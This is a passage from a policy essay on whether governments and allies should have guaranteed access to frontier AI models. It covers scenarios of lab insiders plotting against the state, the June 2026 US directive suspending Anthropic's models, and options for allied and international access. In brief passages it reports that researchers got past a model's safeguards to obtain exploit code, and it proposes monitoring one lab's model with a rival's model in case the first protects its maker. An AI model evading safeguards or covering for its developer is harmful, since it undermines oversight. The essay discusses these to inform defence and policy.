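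The government has a better chance of detecting the attack. Agents running the lab's own model could watch the two networks for intruders, and a rival lab's model could check the same activity in case the lab's model was protecting its maker. Even if the plotters got in, spotting them a day before the election would give officials time to disconnect the systems, if someone already had the authority to do it.

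If nobody spotted the plotters, they would probably cut off the government's access to their model just before they struck. That would break the law, and a judge could order the lab to restore service, but that might take hours. Until then, agencies could use only models that the lab couldn't switch off, such as a hosted copy or a rival's model, so a legal right to access might not be enough without one of these backups.

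With a backup, the state could use its ordinary powers effectively. The Treasury could restore its payment records, commanders could switch to another network, and the FBI could arrest the four plotters while cloud companies shut down their chips. The government might suffer serious damage but survive. A guarantee that included hosting and a second lab would therefore help in this case, even though the government's output would remain far below the lab's.

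### A slow campaign of persuasion

Now suppose the same four people stay within the law. Over three years they use their model to work out what each member of Congress wants. They offer one member helpful research and build a data centre in another's district. They support friendly candidates and sell cheap AI services to departments until the departments can't easily work without them. They want Congress to repeal the guarantee and leave the company almost free of oversight.

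With its small AI budget, Congress couldn't match the lab's output, and the executive branch shouldn't try to match it with an AI-run campaign of its own. Forethought says officials shouldn't use government AI to strengthen their hold on power, and a government that tried to out-persuade a company could easily end up doing that. Congress needs enough AI to analyse the lab's proposals and find out who benefits, which is far less than the lab would use to promote them.

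The campaign would be hard to detect because it is legal and each part looks harmless on its own. Forethought notes that some misuse may become visible only across many sessions. The lab's records of internal use would be the best evidence of the pattern, but a right to use the model doesn't include access to them. Without them, congressional staff could have a model check whether speeches, donations, research reports and draft laws trace back to the same company. A model several months old could probably do this well. Members of Congress would then have to decide whether the campaign was dangerous or just effective.

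The survival standard barely fits, because the police, the army and the courts would all still be working at the end of the three years. But the officials in charge of them might rely on the lab for advice, or owe it their seats, and see no reason to act against it. Emergency powers and control over chips are useless if the people who hold them don't want to use them. Congress could also repeal the guarantee before anyone had used it to investigate the campaign.

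Three years would help the defenders in one respect, because that period would include at least one congressional election and give journalists and rival companies a chance to object. They would do this better with good models of their own, as would Congress and the courts. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, though that agreement didn't promise unreleased models.

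Forethought also wants labs to disclose who uses their AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. If the four had to report that their private project was using thousands of agents to study members of Congress, those members would have good reason to ask why. This disclosure would probably do more to stop the campaign than giving the NSA the lab's newest model.

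## Should access go only to the home government, or also to allies and international bodies?

If a US president sided with a lab's executives, the White House could order every federal agency to stop using the lab's models, but it couldn't give that order to the British or Japanese government. An ally with the same model could therefore be a more independent check than another American agency. This supports Forethought's advice to share powerful abilities with trusted foreign governments. Allies also have their own networks to defend, since executives who could break into the US Treasury could probably break into the French Treasury too.

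A guarantee could cover only the lab's home government, or it could also include selected allies or an international body. In June 2026 the United States showed that it could cut off every foreign user within hours, so any guarantee to other countries depends on what stops it from doing so again.

### The June cut-off

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The government didn't publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls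 Directive"*.

In its letter, the Commerce Department didn't explain the security concern in any detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the concern arose because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order deprived allied defenders of a valuable tool while doing little to hinder attackers.

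Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic's foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5, the version most useful for defending networks.

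The directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees but not its American ones. An American executive could therefore have kept using a model after the British government lost access to it. Export controls may keep a dangerous model away from foreign criminals, but they can also widen the gap in access between a lab's insiders and friendly governments.

### What European governments concluded

Britain asked for an exemption over the weekend after the order, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. At the G7 summit that week, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that France wouldn't buy models if someone could "just flip the switch" overnight, the German broadcaster DW reported. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models.

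The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners. It concluded that Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to Euronews (2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making it normal to cut off foreign services. French politicians from different parties called for European models, including the centrist Gabriel Attal and the nationalist Jordan Bardella, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

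European policy changed less than the speeches suggested. On 7 July, the Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity with nine measures but no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for Euronews, found that the plan offered mostly recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies. In the short run, the EU was still asking those companies for access to the same models.

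RUSI expects exclusion to push countries towards national models, though it doubts that such models will make them truly independent. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock has announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Countries that can't afford one may rely on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. The United States could then lose influence over how other countries use AI and still not keep the technology from them.

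The damage to trust may also outlast the order. Cameron Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that the leaks led other countries to look for alternatives to American technology, and that Europe's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. He counts some 46 governments funding about 135 sovereign AI projects, though many of these began before the cut-off.

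National models would be a limited substitute for access to the leading lab's model. The UK AI Security Institute's network tests suggest that a British model one generation behind might miss flaws that an American lab's insiders could find. It would still be good enough for some investigations, and the US government couldn't switch it off. But the British government would also need a way to check the executives and engineers responsible for it.

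### What other governments have

In 2023 three leading labs promised the British government "early access" to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, pointed out that nobody had yet put the promise into practice. They wanted the access to help officials foresee risks and opportunities, but doubted that it would be enough by itself. They proposed that labs also report a model's abilities and computing power before, during and after training. Officials would have learned about models earlier but gained no right to use them for government work.

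Britain's main achievement since then has been in testing. Its AI Security Institute examines leading models before release under voluntary arrangements, and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. The US order that came three days after the launch made no exception for Britain.

Even testing can require American consent. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic didn't give the institute its newer Mythos 5.1. By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain had the expertise and the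 labs' cooperation, but it still lost access to a new model for a time.

The EU has a stronger legal position because the AI Act gives its AI Office binding powers to test models. The office can also bring in independent experts to do the evaluations. However, RUSI reports that labs are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator. The Act's duties generally begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own staff. And if the US government forbade a lab to share a model that the EU had demanded, the lab would probably obey the US government, which could arrest its executives.

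Some organisations abroad have used Mythos operationally. At the start of June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. National Technology News' *Anthropic extends Mythos access to 150 new organisations in 15 countries* cites a report that the countries included Canada, Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Many of the new partners supplied widely used software, so the governments of those countries may have benefited mainly from safer products. The June order did not apply to Anthropic's older models, so partners abroad could presumably keep using the first Mythos model.

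ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is the clearest case of a foreign public body getting the model itself. Negotiations began in late May. The NSA had been using an earlier Mythos model since April. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA's terms also allow for some operational use, but the Commission hasn't confirmed any. According to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, ENISA may use the model only for defence and doesn't have version 5.1.

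Techzine also lists NATO among roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing. NATO is therefore the closest example of an international body having a frontier model, though its participation doesn't show that it runs Mythos on its own networks. Other allied governments have received only information. For example, Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that OpenAI briefed members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance on its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in April.

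No foreign government has a known right to use an American lab's unreleased model for its own work.

### Who should choose the recipients?

Anthropic itself chose the first recipients of Mythos. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes the 12 named partners as mainly US technology companies and banks. When Anthropic expanded the programme in June, it looked for organisations for which an attack on their code would be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

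This is a sensible way to protect the largest number of people quickly, but a poor way to choose which governments get access. New Zealand has about five million people, so even an attack that brought down its entire government would affect far fewer people than that figure. An American company is likely to see those who protect software that Americans use as the most important defenders, while a New Zealander may see the country's own cyber agency that way.

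A lab could instead favour democracies, and give their governments time to repair their systems before a dangerous model became widely available. Under the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses. A lab that helped an authoritarian leader hack opponents would plainly be ignoring them. But the principles include no test for which governments are democratic enough to receive a model, and three kinds of case would be especially hard to decide.

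In a country where two rival administrations claim to govern, each could say it needs the model to protect the power grid. Whichever side got the model would also learn where the grid was weakest. If the lab refused both, it would leave the grid exposed and might help the side with better hackers. American companies have a bad record of taking sides in other countries' power struggles, and a lab's safety team is no better qualified to do it.

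An ally may also become less democratic after it receives a model. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy even in hindsight, and governments usually abandon it gradually. A lab that waited for certainty might still be supplying a leader who had already used the model against the opposition. If it acted early, it could cut off a legitimate government over one disputed election. The lab can stop the service if the ally uses the model through the lab's servers, but nobody could recall a copy of the weights from the ally's own machines.

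Rivals might demand the same access. If a small democracy on Russia's border got a frontier model to secure its networks, Russia could threaten it until it shared its login details or its findings. China could tell an AI company's suppliers that they would lose business unless Chinese agencies got the model too. A large ally might be able to refuse such demands, but a small one would need other countries to protect it, which an AI company can't do.

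For these reasons, elected governments should decide who gets access. American officials have since taken over much of that decision from the labs but, like the labs, haven't published their criteria. RUSI argues that "trusted partner" serves as a political label instead of a technical definition of access. It wants governments and labs to agree on criteria, publish them, and limit what each recipient can access and for how long.

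Some of these criteria could be fairly objective. A law could require a recipient to have a defence treaty with the lab's home country, pass an independent security inspection and keep logs that outside auditors can read. It could also list events that would suspend access, such as the cancellation of a national election. These rules wouldn't settle every case, and a treaty requirement would exclude some neutral democracies. But a country that didn't meet them would know why and could challenge the decision.

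### What Britain got from the Quebec Agreement

Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement as a precedent for governments sharing decisions about a dangerous technology. US President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill signed it in August 1943, while both countries were working on the atomic bomb. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed to get each other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving others information about it. A committee in Washington of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian oversaw the joint work.

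Under the agreement, scientists working on the same problem could exchange their findings fully, but the committee had to approve any exchange about designing, building or running the large plants. British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, but Britain didn't get any bombs or a right to them, and the plants stayed under American control.

Britain had a say in how the United States used the bomb. In July 1945 its representatives on the committee formally agreed to using the bomb against Japan. There is little sign that they seriously considered refusing, so we can't tell from the agreement whether an ally's veto could restrain a president who disagreed.

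The arrangement didn't last long after the war. Roosevelt had kept it secret from Congress, which passed a law in 1946 that ended most of the cooperation. Britain gave up its right of consent in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952. Close nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958. An AI agreement between two leaders could fail the same way, so allies would want Congress to write their access into law.

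The wartime project also showed the danger of adding people to a secret programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would get the finished product instead of a design.

Governments couldn't copy the consent rule exactly, because an agency may send a model thousands of requests a day, and leaders couldn't discuss each one as they could a decision to drop a bomb. They could instead require consent for particular kinds of use, such as large cyberattacks on another country. The closest equivalent for a guarantee would be a promise not to cut off an ally without consulting it first. In June 2026, such a promise would have helped Britain more than the right to be told about new models.

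### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

On 9 November 2026 governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, including Canada and France, and says the declaration is still open to new signatures. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, names nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include OpenAI and Anthropic but not the United States, China or Google.

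The signatories agreed to develop common methods for evaluating models, publish non-sensitive findings, and warn each other about serious incidents. The opening of the text says advanced AI should be "widely available to all", but none of the commitments gives a government the right to use a model.

In the one commitment that does concern internal use, developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and when only their own staff are using them. This could help if a model behaved dangerously, but it would do little about a dangerous executive, because the company would control the shutdown. The governments' promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels would be more useful in that case, since an employee could report a secret project to officials.

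*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement. Stronger enforcement wouldn't do much to help a government that wants to use the models, because it would only enforce promises about testing and reporting.

Al Jazeera reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a separate appeal on 23 November for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. This is also a call for supervision, and the reported appeal does not include a right to use the models.

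### Comparing the three designs

| | Home government alone | Chosen allies too | An international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on lab insiders | Can investigate, arrest and seize computers | More defenders and investigators, but no power to arrest anyone in the lab's country | Could analyse evidence and raise an alarm, but has no police |
| Check on the home government | Only through its own legislature, courts and auditors | Stronger, if the home government can't easily cut allies off | Potentially the strongest, unless the home government can block it |
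| Enforcement | National law | A treaty that the home country also writes into law | The same, plus agreement among the members |
| Main risk | A president controls the best AI | Theft, or an ally that misuses the model | Slow decisions, leaks and quarrels over who belongs |

Every design has to include the home government, because only it can send police to the lab and its laws can bind the lab directly. Google DeepMind is a harder case because it has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Britain could question the staff in London, but the US government could still stop the company from supplying a model that ran in American data centres.

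If only the home government had access, however, a president allied with a lab's leaders would face no one abroad with equally good AI. Congress and the courts might still resist, but other countries couldn't easily help them check what the model was doing. The rest of the world would also have to trust American agencies to use the model responsibly, and the NSA's foreign targets might reasonably doubt that they would.

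Suppose a lab's executives and the president agree to use an unreleased model against the president's opponents. If Britain had the same model, its cyber agency might recognise the resulting attacks and warn Congress or the public. It could also secure British networks in case they were attacked next. But Britain couldn't seize the lab's servers, and the president could dismiss its warning as foreign interference. British intelligence might also have its own reasons to exaggerate, so Congress would need a model too, to check the claim itself.

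That warning would also depend on Britain keeping its access while the president wanted to end it. If the model ran on the lab's servers, another directive could cut Britain off as quickly as in June. A copy on British machines would stay useful for a while without updates, but Britain could retrain it to remove safeguards or use it for purposes the agreement prohibited.

Allies have some leverage. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain, including advanced lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. They could offer to cooperate on American export controls in return for dependable access to models. Withdrawing that cooperation would work too slowly to help in an emergency, since a lab's existing chips would keep running, but the threat of withdrawal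 might persuade Washington to sign an agreement beforehand.

In June, G7 leaders considered a similar arrangement that would let "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, use advanced American models, according to Rose, Rinke and Payne in *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. This would have eased the ban on foreign users, but the partners wouldn't be much of a check on Washington if it could drop them at will.

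An international body would be the fairest way to include countries that aren't close American allies, but it would also be the hardest option to run. The German Marshall Fund thinks existing international export control groups can't keep up with AI, because they have many members, decide by consensus and update their lists slowly. A body that took three months to approve a model couldn't use it during the weeks when the lab's lead might matter most. Members that distrusted each other would also argue over whose networks the model should examine, since any flaws it found could be attacked as well as repaired.

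Computing power limits how far access can extend to allies or international bodies. A guarantee might reserve 1% of a lab's computing capacity for the home government, and giving ten allies the same share each would take another 10%. Allies could instead share one reserve or pay for extra chips, but a small country might then have to wait while larger ones used the model.

It would make sense to give access first to the home government and a few allies, and to give an international body the work that needs less speed and secrecy, such as comparing test results and investigating incidents. Like American agencies, the allies could combine a cleared cloud service with an older copy of the model on their own machines. Congress could extend the illustrative clause's 72-hour limit on suspensions to allies, and make it bind the President as well as the lab. A president could still break that law,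 but a British or Japanese agency could use its older copy while American courts dealt with the violation.
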